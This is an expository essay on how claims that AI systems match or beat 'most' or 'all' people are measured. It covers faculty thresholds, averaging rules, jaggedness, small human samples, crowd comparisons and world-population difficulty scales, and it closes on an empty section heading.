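### Half of people on each faculty, far fewer on all ten

DeepMind's framework, which ranks a system against a human sample on each of ten faculties separately, has the problem with "most" on a larger scale. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match "at least 50% of the human sample". That is true by definition on any one faculty, but it may not be true across all ten.

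A system exactly at the median on each of the ten faculties matches only those people on all ten who are at or below the median on every one. If the faculties were independent, each person would have a one-in-two chance of being at or below the median on each faculty. The system would then match (1/2)<sup>10</sup> of people on all ten, or 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1%). The same share of people would be above the median on all ten.

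Human abilities are not independent. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. To see how much this helps, suppose that scores on the *n* faculties follow a joint normal distribution and that every pair has the same correlation *ρ*. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, give the share of people above the median on all of them as

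E[Φ(*Z*√(*ρ*/(1−*ρ*)))<sup>*n*</sup>].

*Z* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, Φ(*x*) is the share of that distribution below *x*, and E means the average over all draws. When *ρ* is 0.5, the square root is 1. Φ(*Z*) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of its *n*th power is 1/(*n*+1). For ten faculties that is 1/11, or about 9%.

One can get the same answer without the integral. Correlations of 0.5 arise if each faculty score is the sum of two parts with equal variance, both measured from their averages: a general part *g*, which is the same for all ten of a person's scores, and a separate part for each faculty. A person is below the median on everything if all ten separate parts are smaller than −*g*, which makes −*g* the largest of eleven independent draws from the same distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the largest, so the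 chance is 1 in 11.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, chosen to make the calculation easy, and real correlations differ from pair to pair. The same formula gives a share of about 4% if every correlation is 0.3 and about 23% if every correlation is 0.8. The share reaches 50% only if every correlation is perfect, so that anyone above the median on one faculty is above it on all of them.

Burnell and colleagues' "at least 50%" is therefore right for each faculty taken separately. Under the normal model it is also right for a person's average over the ten faculties, because a system at the median on every faculty is also at the median of the averages. It is wrong if it means that half of people are no better than the system on any faculty. With correlations of 0.5, ten people in eleven would do better on at least one faculty than a system at the median on all ten. To match or beat the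 same half of people on every faculty, a system would need to be at about the 86th percentile on each if the correlations are 0.5, and at about the 93rd if the faculties are independent.

At the 99th percentile, the gap between the two readings mostly closes. At most 1% of people are ahead of such a system on any one faculty. Even if these were different people for each of the ten faculties, they would make up at most 10% of the population, so the system matches at least 90% of people on all ten, whatever the correlations (the union bound). The figure would be 90.4% if the faculties were independent, and 99% if the same 1% of people led on all of them. Burnell and colleagues describe this profile as matching "almost anyone", which is fair if "almost" allows up to one person in ten to be better at something. For a system at the median, the union bound guarantees nothing, since ten groups of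 50% could include everybody. It guarantees that a system matches half of people on all ten faculties only if the system is at the 95th percentile or above on each.

Burnell and colleagues also mention a stronger test, in which the system must equal or beat the best person in the sample on every faculty. A system could pass this test even if someone in the sample beat it on a single task within a faculty, as E does on task 4. They point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

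### What an average over faculties hides

An average lets strength in one faculty offset weakness in another. This can't cause a system to be wrongly classified as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires full marks in all ten domains. But an overall score below 100% can hide a serious weakness. They warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

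Weighting the domains equally is also a problem. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and zero on memory storage gets nine points from those domains, the same as a system with 90% on knowledge and zero on speed. He thinks the first system lacks something essential to intelligence, while the second is only slow. Giving memory more weight would help only a little, because if it counted for 20% of the total, a system that remembered nothing could still score 80%.

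Fourati changes the kind of average instead. He uses the generalised mean of the domain scores *s*<sub>*i*</sub>,

((1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>,

in which a smaller *p* gives more influence to the lowest scores. At *p* = 1 it is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. A system with 90% on one faculty and 10% on another would get 50%, 30%, 18% and 10% under these four rules.

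For GPT-5, Fourati reports an ordinary average of 58% (the scores have since been revised and now add up to 57%), a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of zero. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the 16% depends heavily on which number he picks. Giving GPT-5 1% for memory storage instead raises its geometric mean to about 39%. Fourati prefers the average over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%. He argues that this fits its low scores on ARC-AGI-2 better than 58% does, but the two scales have no common unit, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

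Using the lowest score alone would hide no weakness, but Fourati considers it impractical because it changes only when the weakest faculty improves. It would also give absurd results for some people. A well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth would score close to zero for auditory processing, and so would be rated as having almost no general intelligence. A rule based on the weakest faculty needs a separate argument that each faculty on the list is indispensable, which is much easier to make for memory than for hearing.

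The choice of rule matters more because AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged". If a system's abilities all rose together, the average and the lowest score would pass any given bar at about the same time. The policy researcher Helen Toner makes this point about AGI in general, arguing that abilities are so uneven that different definitions could be met at widely separated dates.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures how uneven a system's performance is relative to people. It expresses each result as a number of standard deviations above or below the human mean. On a mathematics competition with a human mean of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, it was 1.02 standard deviations below the human mean. The average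 of the two results is +0.49, slightly above the human mean, although the model was well above it on one test and well below it on the other. The average also mixes two reference populations, because the mathematics comparison is with experts. The paper's "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of the results around their own average, which is 1.50 here. It would be zero for a system that was equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind them, on every test.

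They also cap each result, for example at three standard deviations, which matters a lot when a machine is far better than people at one thing. Suppose a system is 50 standard deviations above the human mean on one faculty and two below it on the other nine. Its average is +3.2 without the cap and −1.5 with it. The uncapped average looks superhuman, although about 98% of people would beat the system on any one of those nine faculties.

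A profile of ten faculties is still a set of averages. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI models that answer one question correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to another that looks similar. A model can therefore be very good on average and still be hard to use, because users can't tell where it will fail. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, recommends that providers report performance by category of task, so that organisations can apply their own weights. In the five-person example, the AI solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 and scores 75%, while E solves only task 4 and is joint last with 25%. For an employer whose work is 70% task 4 and 10% each of the other three, the AI would score 30% and E 70%.

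## What a sample of tested people can prove

The threshold formulas use a score for every person in the reference population, but researchers test only some of those people, occasionally as few as five, and infer the other scores. A small sample can be enough to show that a system beats most people, but even a very large one can't show that the system beats everyone.

### Giving people and machines the same test

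A human baseline is most useful when the people and the system take the same test under similar conditions. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) comes close to this with a detective board game. The player reads about a case, visits locations one at a time to collect clues, and answers questions about the crime after each visit. Five computer science students at University College London and 22 AI models followed the same sequence. After a practice case, the students worked through 11 cases with 37 questions. They earned the London Living Wage for all the time they spent, so they had no reason to hurry, and double pay for the top scorer on each case encouraged effort. The same automatic grader marked everyone's answers from 0 to 3. The remaining difference was that the students could keep notes, while the models got all the clues again at each step but never saw their earlier answers.

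Other comparisons match the test conditions much less closely, especially the time allowed. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI's scores with the official results of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Contestants had five hours a day for three tasks, while the AI gave one response per run. The scores are on the same scale, but they don't show who would do better under the same limits.

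The number of attempts can matter even more. A system that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Comparing its best attempt out of ten with a person's only attempt would make it look far more reliable than it is.

Tools are harder to match. Burnell and colleagues want both sides to have the same tools, but they also want to test each system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. If the system can run code and the people can't, the test compares a machine using a computer with people working without one. That may be the right comparison for an employer, but not for someone who wants to know how well each reasons.

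Identical conditions can affect people and machines differently. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave puzzles with several correct answers to 521 people recruited through Prolific and to three AI models. Highlighting some cells of a Sudoku or Minesweeper board, or mirroring the board, changed which answers the models chose but not which answers were correct. People were less sensitive than the models to highlighting but more influenced by the puzzle they had just solved. Giving everyone the same puzzles in the same order therefore does not remove every effect of presentation.

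Some well-known claims of superhuman performance came from much weaker comparisons. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which the best systems had overtaken the human baseline in six. On almost every task, the systems answered the full test but people answered only part of it, as little as 3% in one case. People were paid from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay made some of them careless. This is plausible but hard to check because the tasks differed in more than pay.

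The answer key also contains errors. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, and the question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. The official answer is yes. A careful reader would answer no and lose a mark, while a system may pick up the habits of whoever wrote the answers and be marked correct.

The human scores on SuperGLUE represent different kinds of test-taker. For one task, the researchers averaged the scores of individual people. For six others, they admitted only workers who had done at least as well as the median worker in training, then took the majority answer of five of them. Voting can raise a score a lot. If five people each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. A system that scores 90% would do better than each of the five people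 but worse than their majority answer.

These faults are widespread. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues that found small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and results with no estimate of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, would make such problems easier to spot. It asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

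### How few people a majority claim needs

Suppose researchers choose 100 people at random from the reference population and the system outscores 60 of them. The best estimate of its percentile is 60. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval from 50.2 to 69.1. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of samples. The whole interval is above 50, so the result is just enough to support the claim that the system beats most people. If the system outscores 75 of the 100, the interval runs from 66 to 82, which supports the claim much more strongly.

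The number of people who must be tested depends on how close the system is to the median score, and hardly at all on the size of the population. A random sample of 100 gives about as much information about eight billion people as about one city. Estimating a percentile near 50 to within five points takes about 380 people, and to within one point about 9,600.

A random sample of five people is sometimes enough to show that a system beats most people. If the system were no better than the median person, its chance of outscoring all five would be at most (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. In the detective game, GPT-5 scored 2.10 and the best of the five students scored 1.80. This would be good evidence that GPT-5 beats most people in the population the students came from if the researchers had picked them at random, but the students were volunteers from one university department who had answered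 an advertisement that mentioned solving detective cases.

The result for GPT-4.1 is much less clear. Its score of 1.45 was slightly above the students' mean of 1.43, and Leelawat and Griffin describe it as performing at the average human level. But one student's very low score pulled that mean down, and three of the five students scored higher than GPT-4.1. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that it is at the 53rd percentile, with a 95% interval from 0 to 91, so the data can't show whether it beats most students or very few.

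A confidence interval around the human average doesn't give a model's percentile among people, because it describes uncertainty about the average, not how widely individuals vary. *HUME* (2025), a comparison of people with models that represent text as numbers, reports a human score of 45.8 on classifying emotions, with an interval from 32.6 to 59.7. The best model scored 75.4, clearly above the average of the people tested. However, the human annotators agreed with one another only modestly, and *HUME* warns that the model may have learned quirks in the labels instead of a better understanding of emotion.

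None of these intervals corrects for a biased sample. If every volunteer came from the more able half of the population, a system that matched the median volunteer would be at the population's 75th percentile. Testing more volunteers of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave the bias unchanged. Romero and colleagues try to adjust for who took the test by extrapolating to the world's population.

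### What it means to beat everyone in the sample

Now suppose the system beats all *n* people in a random sample. Let *q* be the share of the population who would beat it. The chance that none of those people is in the sample is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is large, this chance is tiny, so a clean sweep is evidence against a large *q*. The 95% upper bound is the value at which the chance of a clean sweep falls to 5%:

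(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n* for samples of more than about 30 people.

| People sampled, all beaten | Share who could still beat the system | Out of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 3.6 billion |
| 10 | 26% | 2.1 billion |
| 100 | 3% | 240 million |
| 555 | 0.54% | 43 million |
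| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.4 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 8,000 |

If a system beats all ten people tested, a quarter of the population could still be better than it. If it beats 555, tens of millions of people worldwide could still be better. To rule out even one better person in a million, researchers would have to test about three million people and find that the system beat all of them. The relevant number is how many people took each test, which can be far smaller than the total number of participants. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 486 people attempting 414 candidate game environments, but they made 2,893 attempts in total, or only about seven per environment.

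Proving that nobody is better than the system would require testing almost everyone. If exactly one person in the world could beat it, a random sample would have to include 95% of humanity to have a 95% chance of including that person. One person who reliably beats the system is enough to disprove the claim, so contests that seek out the best people are a more practical test than random samples.

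The bound takes into account that the system won, but not by how much. A large margin can make testing more people unnecessary. People know that a calculator is better than anyone at multiplying ten-digit numbers without testing three million people, because its lead is enormous and they know enough about human memory and speed to be confident that nobody will close it. This argument doesn't work when a system is only slightly ahead of the best person in the sample.

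### GPT-4.5 and the 555 Americans

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI predicted social norms more accurately than every person in a sample of 555 people in the United States. Participants rated how appropriate various behaviours were in various situations, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. The survey combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, making 555 scenarios as well, and each person rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

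The researchers asked GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model, to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario, and averaged its five answers per scenario. They then scored the model and every participant by mean absolute error, the average distance between a set of ratings and the group's averages. If the group's average for a scenario is 6.4, a rating of 8 has an error of 1.6. GPT-4.5's mean absolute error was 0.68 points, lower than any participant's.

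Part of GPT-4.5's lead came from the response format. It could answer to two decimal places, while people had to choose whole numbers. When the average is 6.4, the model can answer 6.4, but a person who knows the average exactly can do no better than 6, an error of 0.4. When Strimling and colleagues rounded the model's answers to whole numbers, its error rose to 0.75 and it beat 553 of the 555 participants instead of all 555. So whether GPT-4.5 passed the every-individual threshold in this sample depends on whether its answers are rounded. Rounding also raises the 95% upper bound on the share of people who would beat it, from about 0.54% to about 1.1%.

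A larger difference is that GPT-4.5 had to predict the average rating, while the participants gave their own opinions and were scored as wrong by any distance from the average. Suppose half of a group rates a behaviour 3 and the other half rates it 9. The average is 6, so everyone has an error of 3, while a machine that answers 6 has no error even though nobody gave that rating.

Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate a behaviour's appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is, not their personal preference. This is reasonable for fighting in church, where most people know what others think, but less convincing for behaviours that divide people, such as swearing in a bar. Strimling and colleagues agree that the natural next step is to ask people to predict the average too. Until someone does that, the study shows that GPT-4.5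 is very good at estimating American opinion, but not that it would beat all 555 people at the same task.

A model can have the smallest average error without having the smallest error on every scenario. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people gave it an average of 7.72. Only people who rated it 3 or lower were further from that average than GPT-4.5. They made up at most 21% of the raters, because a larger share would have pulled the average below 7.72. At least 78% of the raters were therefore closer to the average than GPT-4.5.

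Three newer models did slightly worse by the same measure. With whole-number answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%. Yet GPT-5's estimates correlated more strongly with the human averages than GPT-4.5's did. The two measures can rank models differently because a system that rates everything one point too high has a perfect correlation but an average error of 1. All four models beat most of the sample by a wide margin, regardless of the decimals or the exact order of the models.

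### Why the best score in a sample is unstable

Whether a system beats everyone in a sample depends on the one person with the best score. In the detective game, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both scored 1.66, and the top two students scored 1.80 and 1.61. If the top student had not taken part, both models would have beaten every human in the study.

Luck affects the best score more than any other. If 555 equally able people each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, most will score near 70 on a test of 100 questions, but the top scorer will typically get about 83. A system that reliably scored 80 would be better than all of them but would still appear to lose to the best human. If the top scorer took a second, similar test, the most likely result would be about 70. Larger samples make this worse because they give more people a chance to be lucky.

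A test's maximum score causes the opposite problem, because no system can outscore a person who reaches it. The more people a tester recruits, the more likely one of them is to reach it.

Very few people are at the top of most distributions, so a sample usually misses them. If scores follow a normal curve, the best of 10 people scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of a million about 4.9. The standard set by "the best human tested" therefore rises with the size of the sample, even when the population stays the same.

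A researcher can extrapolate from the middle of the curve to the top, but the answer depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Leelawat and Griffin fitted a normal curve to their five students and estimated that GPT-5 was at the 98th percentile. After allowing for chance in the choice of students, questions and runs, they put it at the 86th percentile or higher. Without the normal curve, beating all five students shows only that GPT-5 is above about the 55th percentile. Five scores are far too few to check whether the normal curve fits, particularly where GPT-5 falls.

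All this makes the uncertainty around a maximum hard to quantify, as Burnell and colleagues warn in a footnote to DeepMind's framework. The bootstrap, a common method, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the people already tested, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. This works well for a mean or a median. But no new sample can contain anyone better than the best person already tested, and about 63% of the new samples contain that person, so the bootstrap makes the maximum look much more certain than it is.

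### Comparing whole distributions, and then crowds

A researcher who has thousands of human scores can compare an AI with people at many points of the distribution, not just with the average or the best. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) did this for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It used two tests in which the test-taker sees a photograph of someone's eyes and picks the word that best describes the person's emotion or state of mind. The human scores came from an earlier study, in which 17,680 people took the older test and 9,295 took a newer one with a more racially diverse set of faces. Akben and colleagues ran GPT-4o 100 times on each test.

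They lined up the two sets of scores by rank, so that weak runs of GPT-4o faced weak human scores and strong runs faced strong ones. On the newer test, the proportions of correct answers were:

| Position within each group | GPT-4o runs | People |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd percentile | 76% | 38% |
| 25th percentile | 81% | 54% |
| Median | 82% | 65% |
| 75th percentile | 84% | 73% |
| 97th percentile | 90% | 85% |
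| Best | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o's lead shrinks from 38 points near the bottom to 5 points near the top, and it is behind at the very top. Comparing averages (83% against 62%) would not show this. The pattern is similar on the older test, where the best human scored 100% and GPT-4o's best run scored 97%. However, the published figures for GPT-4o's spread on that test contradict each other. One table gives its lowest score as 84%, and another gives its 3rd percentile as 77%.

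GPT-4o's percentile among people comes from comparing its average score with all the human scores, not from the rows of such a table. Those rows match its luckiest runs with the most able people, which makes it look better than it is, because its runs differ only by chance while people also differ in ability. On the newer test, its average of 83% is between the 90th and 95th human percentiles. That easily passes the majority threshold, but more than 460 of the 9,295 people did better.

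Akben and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o "stochastically dominates" people, meaning that a GPT-4o run is at least as likely as a person to reach any given score. The best scores contradict this, since at least one person reached 97% on the newer test and none of the 100 runs did. They assumed dominance at the start of their statistical test and found no significant evidence against it. A few exceptional people among thousands have almost no effect on such a test, but the every-individual threshold depends on them.

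They then drew random groups of 5 to 90 people, took the answer most members had chosen as the group's answer, and did the same with runs of GPT-4o. This reversed the ranking, putting people ahead. They estimated with a statistical model that human crowds were 96% accurate on the newer test and 99.8% on the older one, against 92% and 96% for crowds of GPT-4o runs. The model's coefficients imply that human crowds take the lead on the newer test at about nine members. Mixed crowds, with ten people for every run of GPT-4o, did slightly better than crowds of people alone.

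This is because people make different mistakes, while GPT-4o tends to repeat its own. Suppose 40% of people choose the right answer to a question and 20% choose each of the three wrong ones. Most people get the question wrong, but a large crowd's most common answer will almost certainly be right. If GPT-4o chooses the same wrong answer in 90% of its runs, more runs only make that answer more certain to win. Wang and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in newer models. On a scale from 0, where every answer is the same, to 1, where all the correct answers are equally common, people averaged 0.82 on the study's puzzles and the three models averaged between 0.29 and 0.48.

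A voting crowd is therefore a higher standard than most of its members. The human pool is scored differently, getting a question right if even one person does. On a four-option test the pool's score is almost meaningless, because ten people guessing at random would include at least one correct answer on 94% of the questions. A voting crowd gets a question right only when the correct answer is also the most popular one. How often that happens depends on how the test-makers chose their questions. If they kept only those on which most people pick the official answer, a large enough crowd would score close to 100% whatever the test measured.

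## Scales anchored to the world's population

A system can beat most people on one test and lose to most on another, because the tests differ in difficulty and different people took them. One proposed solution is a world-population scale, which rates each question by the share of all living people who could answer it. Results from any benchmark could then be placed on the same scale, and "human level" would be a position on it.

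### Rating the question

The rating method is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 kinds of demand that a question can make on whoever answers it. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension, attention and logical reasoning, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are volume, which rises with the time a competent person needs to answer, and atypicality, which is higher for questions unlikely to have appeared online or in textbooks. For each kind of demand, a rubric describes levels from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high) and gives three example questions per level.

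Each question gets a separate rating for each demand. Suppose Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings were close to the researchers' consensus, averaging 0.86 on an agreement index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The rubrics can therefore be applied consistently, but agreement between raters can't show whether the levels match the share of people who can answer the questions.

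A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided the question's other demands are lower. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower that score to below 40%. The method's main advantage over an ordinary benchmark score is that the ability would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would be the same.

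Zhou and colleagues matched levels 1 to 5 of the knowledge scales roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They looked at figures for how many people reach each stage and judged that about a tenth as many people could answer questions at each level as at the one below. They then extended this ratio to all 18 scales as a rule of thumb.

### One question on the scale

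In its simplest form, the level *L* of a question is

*L* = −log<sub>10</sub> *p*,

where *p* is the share of the world's population who would get it right. A question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can answer is at level 2. Questions below level 1 are therefore those that 10–100% of people can answer, and questions between levels 1 and 2 are those that 1–10% can answer.

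Romero and colleagues give an example from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. A man's steps are 0.80 metres long, and the number of steps he takes per minute, divided by their length in metres, is 140. The task is to work out his walking speed. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. 19% of the students tested got this right. If the same share of the world's population could do it, the question would be at level −log<sub>10</sub>(0.19) = 0.72, or at 1.02 if half as many could.

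Most of the scale covers rare abilities. A question that half of the world's people can answer is at level 0.30, and questions that 40% and 60% can answer are less than a fifth of a level apart. A question that only one person alive can answer would be at about 9.9, far above the highest level the rubrics describe.

A level describes a question, so it does not directly give a system's percentile among people. A system with an ability of 3 solves half of the questions that one person in 1,000 can solve, but different people may solve different questions. For example, far fewer people could name half of the world's minor rivers than could name any particular one. On average, people solve 0.1% of such questions, so at most one person in 500 can solve half or more. The system is therefore ahead of at least 99.8% of people on those questions, and possibly ahead of everyone.

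### From tested groups to the world

Romero and colleagues tried to replace the rule of thumb with data. They collected text-only questions from five sources that publish how many people got each question right.

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 in reading, mathematics and science |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 in mathematics and science |
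| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Nearly 97,000 people with an average age of 26, about 75% of them in the US, plus later samples | 25 on verbal reasoning and number or letter series |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 people from a British study of adults aged 40–69 | 13, with two minutes for the whole test |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 on arithmetic, word puzzles, geography, science and handling information |

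None of these groups resembles the world's population, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how the whole population would score. In each prompt, they described the people tested, gave the question, its answer and the share who got it right, and asked what share of all people would get it right. They told the models to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and similar factors. They used five models and 27 wordings of each prompt.

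"All people" includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this may make human level easier for an AI to reach than if it were compared with healthy, educated adults. Including them has little effect on the level of a hard question, which would rise by only 0.12 if a quarter of the population were too young to attempt it. But it can decide whether a majority of people can answer a question, because with that same quarter included, a question that 60% of everyone else could answer is one that only 45% of all people could.

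Nobody knows the true world figures, so Romero and colleagues tested the models on a smaller version of the problem. They gave a model the results of one subgroup, such as women or people from one country, and asked it to estimate the result for everyone who took the test. They also reported the error from using the subgroup's result unadjusted.

| Test | Average error of the five models | Error without adjustment | Correlation with true results, models | Correlation without adjustment |
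|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 points | 6.8 points | 0.92–0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points | 0.53–0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, all five models reduced the error. On TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-5 reduced it by less than one point, and the other three models increased it. All five models' predictions also correlated less with the true TIMSS results than the unadjusted scores did. The comparison is approximate because the unadjusted figures are averages across groups, while the models' figures pool all their predictions. Still, it gives little reason to adjust school-test results this way. Romero and colleagues expect better models to overcome the problem. That is possible, but their proposed scale depends on the models they used.

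Estimating a whole sample's results from part of it is also much easier than estimating the world's results from a sample. Women made up 66% of ICAR's original sample, so their results account for most of the overall figure. There is no such overlap when a model uses schoolchildren's results to estimate those of all eight billion people.

The models' estimates for the world's population also differ from each other. On ICAR, DeepSeek's estimates were 17 percentage points from the observed results on average, and those of xAI's Grok 3 were 34 points away. Romero and colleagues call these differences errors, but they appear to compare estimates for the world with the scores of the people tested, which ought to differ. The difference between the models is more worrying because, given these averages, their estimates must be about 17 points or more apart on average and can't both be right.

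### Recalibrating the levels

Romero and colleagues used the world estimates to check whether each step up a scale cuts the number of people who succeed to a tenth. For each kind of demand, they kept the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating. They averaged the estimated difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line through the averages. If the slope is *m*, each further level divides the share of people who succeed by 10<sup>*m*</sup>, the base of the scale.

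| Scale | Base | Fall in the share of successful people from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule, all scales | 10 | 10,000-fold |
| Volume | 32 | About 1 million-fold |
| Attention | 17 | About 87,000-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 670-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | About 7-fold |

If these bases are right, the same level means very different things on different scales. The fitted line for comprehension implies that about 3% of people, or 240 million, could answer a level-5 question. The original rule, written in the same form, implies that about 250,000 could. A system with "level 5 comprehension" would therefore sound exceptional even though very many people could do the same.

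Romero and colleagues see no reason to change scales with bases between 3 and 10, such as the knowledge scale. But over four levels, a base of 5.1 gives a fall only one-fifteenth as large as a base of 10 does, which is a big difference if the scale is meant to measure how rare an ability is.

The bases are uncertain, partly because each line goes through at most five averages. The line for understanding other minds slopes downwards, as if questions with higher ratings were easier, which Romero and colleagues attribute to a lack of examples at levels 3 and 4. Guessing may also make some bases too low. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a quarter of people who guess will be right, so the question will rarely get above level 0.6, however much knowledge it requires.

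### Why the top of the scale is weakest

Each paper defines a level in two ways. Zhou and colleagues base one rule on the share of people who succeed and the other on groups. Under the group rule, a question is at level *l* if at least 95% of random groups of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people include someone who gets it right. They write that the level is the highest number for which this holds, but they must mean the lowest, because larger groups are always more likely to include such a person. Romero and colleagues use two formulas, which differ by half a level.

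| Definition | Share who succeed at level 3 | Share who succeed at level 5 | People alive who succeed at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 95% of groups of 10<sup>*l*</sup> include a success | At least 1 in 334 | At least 1 in 33,000 | At least 240,000 |
| *L* = log<sub>10</sub>(√10/*p*) | 1 in 316 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| *L* = −log<sub>10</sub> *p* | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |

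Romero and colleagues recalibrate using the formula with √10, which puts even a question that everyone can answer at level 0.5. This doesn't affect the bases, because moving every point by half a level leaves the slope unchanged, but it changes the number of people each level represents by a factor of about three.

Choosing one definition would fix that but wouldn't supply the missing data. School tests and short reasoning tests have few questions that only one person in 1,000 can answer, because examiners would learn almost nothing about everyone else from them. The number of people tested also limits how high a level the data can establish. Even if all 189 participants in ReliabilityBench tried a question and failed, the true share of people who could answer it in the population they came from could be as high as 1.6%, which is only level 1.8.

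The low errors on ICAR don't help much here either, because a small error in percentage points can be a large error in levels. Estimating 53% when the truth is 50% moves a question by 0.03 of a level, but estimating 4% when the truth is 1% moves it by 0.6. Above about level 2, estimates of the share of people who would succeed rest mostly on the judgement of the rubric writers or a language model.

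Cultural bias adds to the uncertainty at every level. Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters by how well the estimates fitted. In one, which includes the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, the estimates' correlation with real results was about 0.59. In the other, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates were almost useless for telling which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues argue that the method gets predictably worse with cultural distance from the models' training data. But they formed the clusters from the results, so the clusters were bound to differ somewhat, and Finland is not obviously culturally remote from England. Even if they are right, a world scale can't rely on a method that works best in English-speaking countries, where only a small minority of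 people live.

Better estimates would not remove every cultural choice. In the supplement to the Nature version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that all ways of dividing up ability are "culture-laden".

### Placing groups of people on Epoch's scale

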